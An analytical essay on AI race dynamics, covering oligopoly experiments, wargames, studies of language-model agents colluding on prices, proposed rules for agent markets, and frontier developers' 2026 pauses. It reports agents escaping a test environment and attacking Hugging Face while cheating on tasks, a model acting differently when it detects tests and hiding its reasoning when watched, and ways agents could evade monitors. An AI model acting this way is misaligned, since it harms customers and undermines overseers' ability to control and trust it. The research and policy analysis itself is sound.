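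*Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) compared experimental markets with two, three, four and five sellers under the same conditions. Pairs sometimes cooperated to limit their output. Groups of three tended to produce the Nash equilibrium amount. Groups of four or five never limited their output together. They usually produced at least the equilibrium amount, and some produced nearly as much as they would under perfect competition.

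Later experiments mostly support this finding, according to a review in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*. In 2015, Roux and Thöni found the same difference between two and four sellers in markets where sellers could not punish one another. In 2018, Fonseca and colleagues found that sellers cooperated more as their number fell from six to four and from four to two. In 2014, Waichman and colleagues found more cooperation with two sellers than with three, but the difference was not significant when the players were managers.

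More time does not seem to help larger groups cooperate. In an earlier experiment, sellers competed fiercely for the first 25 to 50 rounds but cooperated more and more over 1,200 rounds. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated the experiment and got the same result with two sellers. With four sellers, no group reached lasting cooperation, and average output stayed above the competitive equilibrium.

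One likely reason is that retaliation is less precise in a larger group. If one of two sellers produces too much, the other knows who did it and can respond by producing more. With four sellers, the same response also hurts two sellers that kept to the limit, and they may mistake it for a new breach. A seller also has to trust three others instead of one.

If these results carried over to AI, two states would have a reasonable chance of restraining themselves without a formal agreement, while half a dozen companies would have very little. But both Fonseca and colleagues and Waichman and colleagues found their effects when the sellers could not communicate. AI developers can talk to one another and make public promises. The sellers also competed for small, regular profits, whereas two developers racing for a single large prize may have far fewer than 1,200 chances to learn to cooperate. A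 shared risk of catastrophe could also give even a large group of developers a reason for restraint that no seller in these experiments had.

### Intelligence Rising

Tabletop exercises have richer settings than these experiments, and their players are often closer to the people who would make the decisions. The players discuss a crisis, negotiate and choose what to do, while a facilitator describes the consequences.

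Intelligence Rising is a game of this kind about the race to build advanced AI. Usually, four teams play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). A game takes four to five hours, or about three in a shortened form. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of its creators, told Axios that attempts to make it even shorter had failed. He and his colleagues also made an online version but find the game more instructive when people play it in person.

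The game grew out of a role-play exercise described in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019). The exercise's designers had run it 30 times by then. Facilitators of Intelligence Rising have since drawn lessons from 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours of play over four years.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks to an Unstable World* describes a simulation in Paris with 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. It was set in 2026, with each team racing to build AGI. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China to hold back its AI development. The moderator told the players that this had made China more likely to invade Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made, and the two nuclear powers were then close to war.

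The players' decision is some evidence of how informed people might behave in a race. The increased risk of invasion is much weaker evidence, because it came from the moderator's judgement, not a decision by the Chinese team. A different moderator might have decided that the export ban would slow China down without provoking it.

The instructions players receive can have just as much influence. In one game from another series of AI exercises, the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI, and it led an international agreement to pause. The humans won that game easily. When China had this role in a second game, the AIs won easily. The difference may partly reflect how much influence each country has over AI, but both outcomes depended on the designers' assumptions about how everyone else would act.

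The original role-play was also meant to educate people, raise awareness and encourage shared visions of beneficial AI. These aims are compatible with research, but they make the results harder to interpret. Players who know a game is about the dangers of a race may look for ways to cooperate because they think that is the lesson, or may act recklessly because nothing real is at stake.

The game is also not a good test of how the number of competitors affects the outcome. When more people attend, the organisers can add Google or a different company as another team. Games with more teams are therefore likely to have more players too, so any difference in the outcome could come from either.

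### American officials and a Chinese moonshot

RAND has run a larger series of exercises, called "Day After AGI". RAND's Girven reports that the team ran 52 two-hour sessions in one year, using nine scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per session on average. Participants play the president's most senior national security advisers, who must agree on a response to a crisis.

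*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the scenario most relevant to a race, which RAND ran six times. The players first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then told them it had passed a threshold that it considered AGI, and asked for the government's support.

Players who expected a large advantage from being first to develop AGI wanted a more aggressive response, even though the government would have had to bypass its usual procedures to carry it out. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favoured speeding up American work or obstructing China's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

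The players had all received the same information, but in effect they disagreed about the payoffs, which both countries know in the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues. They also had to judge whether the claims about China's timetable and the American company's system were true. A government might therefore race or hold back depending on which advisers it listened to.

The exercise cannot show how such a race would develop, because all the players were advising the American president and the scenario had already fixed China's decision. Nobody could respond on China's behalf to an American offer or acceleration. The situation may also have looked more like a race because the players first heard of a rival's huge programme with a 12-month deadline.

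Other reports in the series cover different dangers. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four sessions about a "robot insurgency". In ten exercises, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) presented 119 officials, analysts and other experts with AI-generated biological threats, including a virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. These crises could happen with one AI developer or many, so the exercises provide little evidence about competition between developers.

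In the race scenario, many of the disagreements depended on whether being first would matter for long. The players wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether an AGI gave its owner a lasting advantage. If it did not, the players who favoured the most aggressive response would lose their main reason for it.

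## How AI agents behave in groups, and rules proposed for them

An AI agent pursues a task over many steps, uses tools and sometimes deals with other agents. Companies have begun to let AI agents set prices and negotiate on their behalf. If agents compete and cooperate differently from people, experiments with people are a poor guide to a race in which agents make many of the decisions.

### Language models in the race game

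For *Humans Are More Diverse*, researchers had seven language models play the race that Domingos and Han designed for people. Each model played against a copy of itself, with the same payoffs and the same three levels of risk. The table shows how often players made unsafe moves in the first five rounds:

| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
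| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, was between the other two Gemini models.

GPT-5.4-nano's average was nearly the same as people's, but it played differently. The researchers found eleven common patterns in 760 sequences of moves by people and models. People used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used only two. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences matched none of them. If several companies took advice from the same model, they might all be careful or all be reckless, while a group of human managers would probably include some of each.

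When the maximum risk is 10%, two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones, so a high rate of unsafe moves at that level is not necessarily a failure to cooperate. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in almost every move at that level and in almost none at high risk, roughly in line with the payoffs. Gemini 3 Flash also became more careful as the risk rose, going from 100% unsafe moves at the lowest risk to 54% at the highest. GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 12% to 15% of its moves at every level, so its caution seems to have had little to do with the risk.

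The instructions mattered at least as much as the choice of model. The researchers wrote six descriptions of a company's executive, ranging from very cautious to very risk-seeking, and added one to each model's instructions. Replacing the most cautious description with the least cautious raised the rate of unsafe moves by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's taste for risk hardly predicted how they raced. If a company tells its AI agents to be bold, they might therefore act much more recklessly than bold employees would.

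Two of the models also played in larger groups:

| Players in the race | GPT-5-nano, unsafe moves | GPT-5.4-nano, unsafe moves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

There is no steady trend, and the figures come from only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions. In these races, the companies share a market worth 4 points a round, and a safe company gives up 1 point for its precautions. Three safe companies therefore earn 0.33 points each per round, while five safe companies lose 0.2 each. A model might respond to the payoffs or the longer instructions rather than to the number of rivals. We also can't compare these rates with the two-player ones, because the two-player race uses a different payoff table.

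It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. To test understanding, the researchers put 685 questions about the game to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time, and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Larger models may do much better, but these tests did not include them.

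Qwen's choices also depended on details that would not affect a player who understood the game. In one test, the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and presented the same game through different stories. Six of the stories changed how the model played when P meant safe, but none did when Q meant safe.

These races are therefore better evidence of how particular models react to particular instructions than of how AGIs would compete. As in the experiment with people, the races covered only private risk, and the players could not talk to each other.

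### Agents that set prices

Restraint in the race game represents safety, but sellers who hold back from competing with each other harm their customers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Hammond and more than forty co-authors, distinguishes three ways groups of AI agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents want the same outcome but fail to achieve it. In conflict, they have different goals and fail to cooperate. In collusion, they cooperate at other people's expense.

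Researchers have studied collusion most closely in markets. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own firm's long-run profit, but did not tell it how customers would respond to prices or that its rival was an AI. The agents could see each other's past prices but could not otherwise communicate.

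In this market, a product costs 1 to make. Two firms that each maximise profit in a single round would charge about 1.47, the competitive price, and a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.93. The agents consistently settled above the competitive price. With one set of instructions, their combined profits came close to a monopolist's. With a second set, in which they were told that a lower price usually sells more, they charged less, but still more than the competitive price.

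Each agent wrote notes to itself after every round, and some warned against starting a price war. To test whether these notes affected prices, the researchers restarted a finished run from an earlier round, with an agent's plans replaced by a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set a substantially higher price. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

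AI agents can coordinate on more than prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents decided how much of several products to sell and divided the market among themselves. If each firm stops selling the product that its rival makes more cheaply, production costs fall, but customers have only one seller for each product.

Huck, Normann and Oechssler found that cooperation broke down completely among four human sellers. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested AI agents in a market of the same size, using the cheapest current model from each of four providers with as little reasoning as each provider allows. Each market had four copies of one model, two copies each of two models, or one copy of all four. Lee ran each of these 11 combinations 20 times for 200 rounds. The competitive price in this market is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. If all four sellers charge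 the monopoly price, each earns 0.20 a round. If one cuts its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 and each of the others earns 0.08, so sellers have a considerable incentive to undercut.

The second column below shows how much of the possible gain from collusion the sellers obtained, where 0% means competitive profits and 100% means monopoly profits.

| Models in the market | Gain from collusion | Average price |
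|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

Seventeen of the 20 markets with four Claude agents ended close to monopoly profits. The human sellers chose quantities rather than prices, so they are only roughly comparable to the agents. But four AI agents can evidently hold back from competing to a degree that four people did not. Lee always used four sellers, so the experiment cannot show whether agents would still hold back with five or ten.

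One reason may be that four copies of one model begin with the same guess about a reasonable price, while four people have to guess what the others consider reasonable. Every Gemini agent in every run started at 3.00, and every Claude agent started at 2.50. A shared starting price does not always help the agents, however. Four of the 20 Gemini markets stayed at 3.00, which was so high that each firm made less than half of its competitive profit. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, this was miscoordination, although the agents described it in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

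The GPT agents never settled on a price. In most runs, their profits were low because their prices drifted above what a monopolist would charge and many customers stopped buying, not because competition kept prices down.

Two of the models Lee used also played the race game. GPT-5-nano was the most careful model in the race but could not hold a common price in the market. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the most reckless in the race but among the best at keeping prices high. The two studies used different instructions and settings, but how a model behaves in one game appears to be a poor predictor of whether it will cooperate in another.

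Lee found only weak support for the idea that mixing models might make collusion harder because the agents would no longer share the same habits. On average, mixed markets obtained 31% of the gain and single-model markets 40%, a difference that is not statistically significant. The market with one agent of each model obtained much less than the single-model average (p = 0.017), but this result is not significant after correcting for the seven such comparisons Lee made (p = 0.117). Markets with both Gemini and Claude colluded more than markets with either alone.

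The agent that kept the price high also gained less than some of its rivals. Gemini usually settled at the highest price, and the other models, apart from GPT, charged slightly less and took more of the customers. Once prices had settled, Gemini and Claude cut their own prices in response to a new undercut only about one time in five. A regulator that punished whichever firm led prices upwards would therefore mostly punish firms that had profited less than their rivals.

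Some evidence also comes from real markets. Lee cites a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. Where two stations competed locally, their margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not after only one had.

### Bargaining and deception

Agents that represent different people can also serve some of them better than others. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites early studies in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. The users of weaker assistants got worse deals even though nobody had colluded against them. If assistants bargain thousands of times a day, a small advantage in each deal could add up to a large one.

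Competition may also reward dishonesty. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) describes a simulated economy, La Serenissima, in which 31.4% of agents became deceptive during crises, although nothing in the simulation directly rewarded deception. The deceptive agents reportedly gained wealth 234% faster than honest ones. These figures need independent confirmation because they are second-hand and Ruan works for a foundation that promotes its own digital token as part of the solution.

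### Patchwork AGI

If groups of agents can do things that their members cannot, AGI might first appear as a group. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They all work at Google DeepMind, a frontier developer, and they argue that safety research has concentrated too much on a single powerful system.

A group of agents could, for example, produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One agent takes the request and divides up the work. A second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts revenue and profits from the filings, and a fourth writes and runs code to find trends. The first agent then combines the results. A large enough network of such agents could handle most intellectual work, even if every agent in it had serious gaps in its abilities.

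The main argument for expecting this is economic. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. This creates demand for many specialised agents, and for software that sends each task to the right one. Common communication standards make these agents easier to connect. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if connecting them became almost free, the network could grow faster than anyone could build safeguards for it.

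A patchwork AGI would change the race in two ways. It could emerge without anyone deciding to build it, so each developer's promise to stop before AGI might not prevent it. There may also be no clear moment when it arrives. A company can test its own model, but no company would necessarily see the whole network. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for clusters that keep working closely together. The change could be gradual, or sudden if somebody introduced a better program for dividing up tasks.

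The hypothesis is weaker if single models improve quickly. Tomašev and colleagues supported it partly by noting that most models could not complete software tasks that take people three hours. The best models can now complete much longer tasks, and one of them may soon be able to produce the whole financial report alone. The argument from cost would still apply, because companies could use a strong model for planning and cheaper ones for routine work. But if the planner were generally capable, the result would be an AGI with assistants, and its developer could test and control it much like any other model.

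It is also hard to say when a network counts as AGI, because people might be part of it, for example as experts whom the agents hire for narrow tasks. Companies of people and software already solve problems that none of their members could solve alone. Tomašev and colleagues base the distinction on whether the agents set the goals and coordinate the work. This is reasonable, but it may be difficult to apply to a company whose managers approve whatever its agents recommend.

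### Rules for a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose governing such networks through the markets where agents trade with each other. Their plan has four layers: the rules of the market, minimum standards for each agent, continuous monitoring, and outside regulation. Here is roughly how it would work for a company that wants its agent to sell data analysis to other companies' agents.

The agent would first have to trade inside a bounded market, which *Virtual Agent Economies* calls a sandbox economy. The more permeable its boundary, the more easily events inside can affect the human economy. The paper predicts that a highly permeable agent economy will emerge by accident unless somebody designs a different one. The danger is a crisis that spreads faster than people can react, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs are thought to have caused a sudden collapse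 in American share prices.

The proposal is to control each point of contact between the market and the outside world rather than seal the market completely, because agents in a sealed market could not do anything for people outside it. Agents would get outside data only through approved channels, and a person would have to approve their payments, messages and code before they affected the outside world. Agents might also use their own currency, with limits on exchanging it for ordinary money.

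To enter the market, the agent would need to pass tests of its resistance to attack and show that authorised people could stop it. It would receive an unforgeable digital identity linked to its legal owner. Any agents it created would also need identities, so that any harmful action could be traced to a person or company. Its registered role as a data analyst would determine which tools and data it could use.

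Reputation would then give the agent a reason to behave well. The marketplace could issue a digitally signed certificate each time the agent completed a job, and future customers could check the signature instead of taking the agent's word for its record. The link to a legal owner matters here too, because without it one owner could create a thousand agents that recommend one another, or abandon an agent with a bad record and start again.

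For important tasks, the agent would also deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. The less often the overseer catches offenders, the larger the bond must be. If cutting corners earns an agent 10 and the overseer catches one case in five, the bond must be more than 50 to make cutting corners unprofitable. If the overseer catches one case in a hundred, the bond must be more than 1,000. No bond could cover a catastrophe, so this method suits harms that an owner can afford to pay for.

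To make audits possible, the market would keep a record of the agents' transactions and decisions. Each entry would contain a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone altered an old entry, it would no longer match the code in the next one. Investigators could trace a harmful result through several agents to the decision that caused it.

The market would also charge agents for the harm they do to others, which economists call a Pigouvian tax. In the earlier example, each of ten companies gains 3 by polluting but costs the owners of every company 1. The charge for polluting would be 9, the total harm to the owners of the other nine companies, so a faithful AGI would advise its owners not to pollute. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a shared database. An agent that filled it with near-copies of existing entries would pay a high fee because it would make searches slower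 and less accurate for everyone, while an agent that added new, accurate information would pay very little. A small tax on every interaction could also discourage agents from flooding others with offers.

Automatic limits would apply if trading suddenly accelerated or a group of agents gained new abilities unusually fast. The market could make transactions more expensive, isolate the agents involved or pause nonessential activity. It could also separate some activities, for instance by letting agents that run code contact agents that hold sensitive data only through a monitored gateway. Outside the market, the plan relies on liability law, insurance, limits on the computing power that any group of agents can accumulate, and common standards between countries.

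*Virtual Agent Economies* also proposes a fairness rule based on work by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user would receive the same amount of agent currency, which their agents would use to bid for computing power, data and other shared resources. The aim is for nobody to prefer another user's purchases and remaining currency to their own. This would help people who have less money, but a more capable agent could still bid more skilfully and do more with what it bought.

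### What researchers have tested

Nobody has yet tested the whole plan, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of its parts still need to be developed. In the closest experiment, a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues that Lee describes, pairs of agents from the same or different providers competed in a market. Instructions not to collude did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. This supports the idea that the market needs rules with consequences, though the study covered only two sellers at a time and a kind of collusion that the researchers already knew how to measure.

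A small proof-of-concept study has also tested auctions in which agents compensate one another for giving way. According to *Virtual Agent Economies*, the results were good as long as the agents could judge how giving way now would affect them later.

Other evidence suggests that agents are not ready for such a market. Ruan cites a benchmark in which combined attacks on AI agents succeeded 84% of the time on average across ten scenarios. Many of these agents would presumably fail a serious entry test. Ruan extends the proposal by giving different parties the power to set an agent's rules, carry out its task and judge the result, and works through a design for international payments. The design shows in detail how the rules might fit together, but it does not test whether they work.

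Versions of several of the measures already exist in human markets. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, professionals have licences, and governments tax pollution. These precedents make the plan more plausible, but people in those markets act much more slowly than AI agents and usually have more to fear from a fine or a ruined reputation.

### Objections

Human approval is the part of the plan most likely to fail as the market grows. If 1,000 agents each take one action a minute that affects the outside world, people have to review 60,000 actions an hour. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each can handle 30 an hour, so the market would need 2,000 reviewers working at all times. They could review only the riskiest actions, but then someone, probably another AI, would have to identify them. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a highly capable system might deliberately overwhelm or manipulate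 its reviewers.

The plan depends on its layers failing for different reasons. If each of four layers misses 10% of harmful actions and the failures are independent, one harmful action in 10,000 gets past all four. If the layers all miss the same actions, one in ten does. Some overlap seems likely, because AI systems would do much of the monitoring and judging, and those systems might share a flaw with the agents they supervise.

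Collusion is especially hard for monitors to detect. Suspicious payments between agents leave traces in the records, but the agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment kept prices high without exchanging messages. High prices may also have innocent causes, such as rising costs. Researchers in a laboratory can compare prices with the competitive price they calculate, but a regulator in a real market usually can't. Agents might also learn to stay just below any threshold that triggers an investigation, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest keeping some thresholds secret. This would make it harder for honest owners to know whether they were complying, and for outsiders to check that the monitors treated everyone alike.

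Tomašev and colleagues argue that a network of agents may still be easier to govern than a single AGI, because outsiders can see the agents' transactions but not a single system's reasoning. This is a good argument when the agents have different owners and have to trade. It is less convincing when one company runs thousands of agents, because they can work together without trading, and the company doesn't need to enter the market until it wants to sell the result.

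The market's operator would also have a great deal of power, because it could exclude agents, freeze their assets and stop all trade. There might then be many models and owners but only one centre of power. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, could take control of these functions and use them as weapons. Dividing the functions among several operators would reduce that danger, but the operators would then have to agree on when to stop a dangerous group of agents.

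The rules could also start a race to cut safety checks. These checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careful agents may lose customers to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that buyers will pay more for certified agents. Buyers have a reason to do so if the certificate protects them from bad work, but much less reason if it mainly protects other people. Markets could compete in the same way, since an operator that required human approval for every payment would lose business to one that did not. No single company or country can decide how closely the agent economy connects to the human one, which *Virtual Agent Economies* describes as a collective action problem. The plan could reduce the pressure on agents to cut corners, but only if the companies and governments behind them resisted the same pressure first.

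## What AI developers have done under competition

Frontier AI developers already face competitive pressure. During 2026, several paused work, promised restraint and asked governments to slow the whole industry, but they also kept releasing stronger systems. Most of the information about the pauses comes from the companies themselves.

### How close the leading developers are

Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* lists four top American AI companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI (also called SpaceXAI). Meta also trains advanced models, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek.

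The gaps between leading AI developers seem to be short. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He also wrote that they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (reported in Freedom Bunker, 2026, *Skynet With A Press Office*). These are one competitor's estimates, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the American lead over China is larger, especially if Chinese developers had to advance the frontier themselves instead of following.

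Catching up is easier than leading because a developer can train its model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation, or steal the better model. In early 2025, DeepSeek showed how quickly a follower can catch up by releasing a freely downloadable model that rivalled the best American ones. Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast on the case for slowing AI, says it reportedly used a fraction of the computing power.

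At least three companies claimed some kind of lead in 2026. Amodei said Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. OpenAI called its Astra model the world's most intelligent when it came out, and in November Google said its Gemini 4 Neon ranked first on an index of coding agents. Each company chose its own measure, so these claims do not show how often the lead changed.

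The race does not yet look winner-take-all. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars. Anthropic did so on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). These valuations are only weak evidence, because investors might value both companies highly if they expected one to win everything but did not know which.

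AI systems that do AI research could make a small lead more decisive. Rodriguez points out that if OpenAI pauses for a month today, its competitors gain about a month. If a competitor's AI could do four months' research in one, that competitor would gain four months. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Developers may therefore act as if they were competing for a single large prize, even while the market today supports several developers.

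### Safety rules that depend on rivals

In 2025, OpenAI changed its safety framework so that it could weaken its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without them, according to Rodriguez. One argument for this change is that OpenAI's safeguards do little good if a criminal can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model.

That argument applies to misuse but not to loss of control. If each poorly controlled system had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, a second one would raise the total risk from 5% to nearly 10%. If all developers had such a clause, one careless release could also lead the others to lower their standards, much as players in Domingos and Han's experiment tended to copy a rival's last unsafe move.

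Anthropic also made its restraint more dependent on competitors. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral pledge to pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes another Anthropic slowdown pledge, which applied only if every rival did the same. If three rivals each had an independent 70% chance of agreeing, all three would agree only about a third of the time.

Even a conditional pledge is better than none in a coordination game. A company that makes one assures its rivals that their restraint would not be wasted, and it loses nothing if they refuse to hold back. The pledge is much less useful if each company decides for itself whether the others have done enough.

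### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a contained test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on their assigned tasks. OpenAI also found that Astra was extremely good at hacking, and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests.

Siegler (2026) observed in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the frontier seemed almost to have paused by mid-August. He compared this to a Formula One race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. But AI companies had no official directing them to slow down and no formal agreement to do so. The lull shows that rivals can slow down at about the same time without a treaty, though each may have slowed because of its own problems.

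In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. Two months later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause came at a "real competitive cost". Outsiders cannot easily measure how much it hurt OpenAI's competitive position, because they do not know when the models would otherwise have been ready. OpenAI also postponed its stock market listing, and Altman attributed the delay to safety concerns.

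Astra's release suggests that a pause can end before the safety questions are settled. According to Rodriguez, Astra detected about half the time that researchers were testing it, so its good behaviour in the tests was hard to interpret. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez explains such decisions by noting that a company can lose customers, investors and researchers each week it waits. This is plausible, but the release alone does not show that competition was the reason.

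### From a letter to an accord

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Amodei. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Abraham and colleagues also think common knowledge of the danger matters. The letter made the employees' fears public but left each company free to act as before.

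In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on developers to slow their progress so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI was advancing much faster because it had begun to help build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown how misaligned agents could act together. He worried that in six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet's computing resources and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

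Amodei thought that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three parts:

- Developers would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
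- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked AI progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of all four top companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman also said that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed that the whole industry needed to slow down, although several of Meta's senior researchers had signed the July letter.

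Martin thinks Anthropic and OpenAI see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. But if that assurance would be enough to make them slow down, they are in a coordination game.

Public statements cannot show which game the companies are playing, because a company that planned to keep racing would also want its rivals to slow down. Their later conduct is not much clearer evidence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Neither company broke a clear promise, because Amodei had written that pacing did not mean an end to training or technical progress, and the companies had not agreed on a speed.

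On 29 September, the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to police themselves. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) names SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as signatories. At a meeting on 3 December, they set dates for some of its measures:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
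|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that stop models entering digital systems unexpectedly |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These measures could make a careless developer easier to identify, but none of them limits how fast a company may develop AI. A developer could hire an auditor, improve its controls and still train its next model as quickly as possible.

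### Whether antitrust law blocks a joint slowdown

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, because such agreements usually harm customers. A promise by the four leading companies to delay their next models could resemble the production limits in the Cournot experiments, even if its purpose were safety.

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports Altman's view that OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption.

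These positions are compatible. A company can pause without an agreement with its rivals, and competitors can often share safety methods or adopt common tests if they do not use them to exclude others. Agreeing to limit how fast or how far they develop their products is legally riskier. A law that imposed the same limit on everyone would avoid that risk, because the companies would not have to agree among themselves.

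Antitrust law is therefore a poor excuse for a company to do nothing, but it could deter the agreements most likely to slow the race. A single dominant developer could slow down without a competitor's consent, while several rivals might need the government's help to coordinate a slowdown lawfully.

### Two proposals on one day

Voluntary restraint had not led to any new law by 30 November, when Amodei and OpenAI's leaders published new proposals within hours of each other. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article, quotes Amodei as writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

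Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation:

- Companies would assess risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block dangerous ones.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A new model would have to wait before it could help build a more capable one.
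- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before they advanced further.

Altman and Brockman instead proposed that developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before exceeding each limit. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if they could no longer understand it. They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

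OpenAI suggested comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, and it is hard to compare between companies because their training data and their models' ways of dividing up text differ. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and the later model is far more capable.

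OpenAI began to publish its own perplexity figures, a real concession because they help competitors judge its position. But outsiders cannot verify these figures because they come from OpenAI's internal code. Even if they could, better information might not make the race safer, as Emery-Xu and colleagues found.

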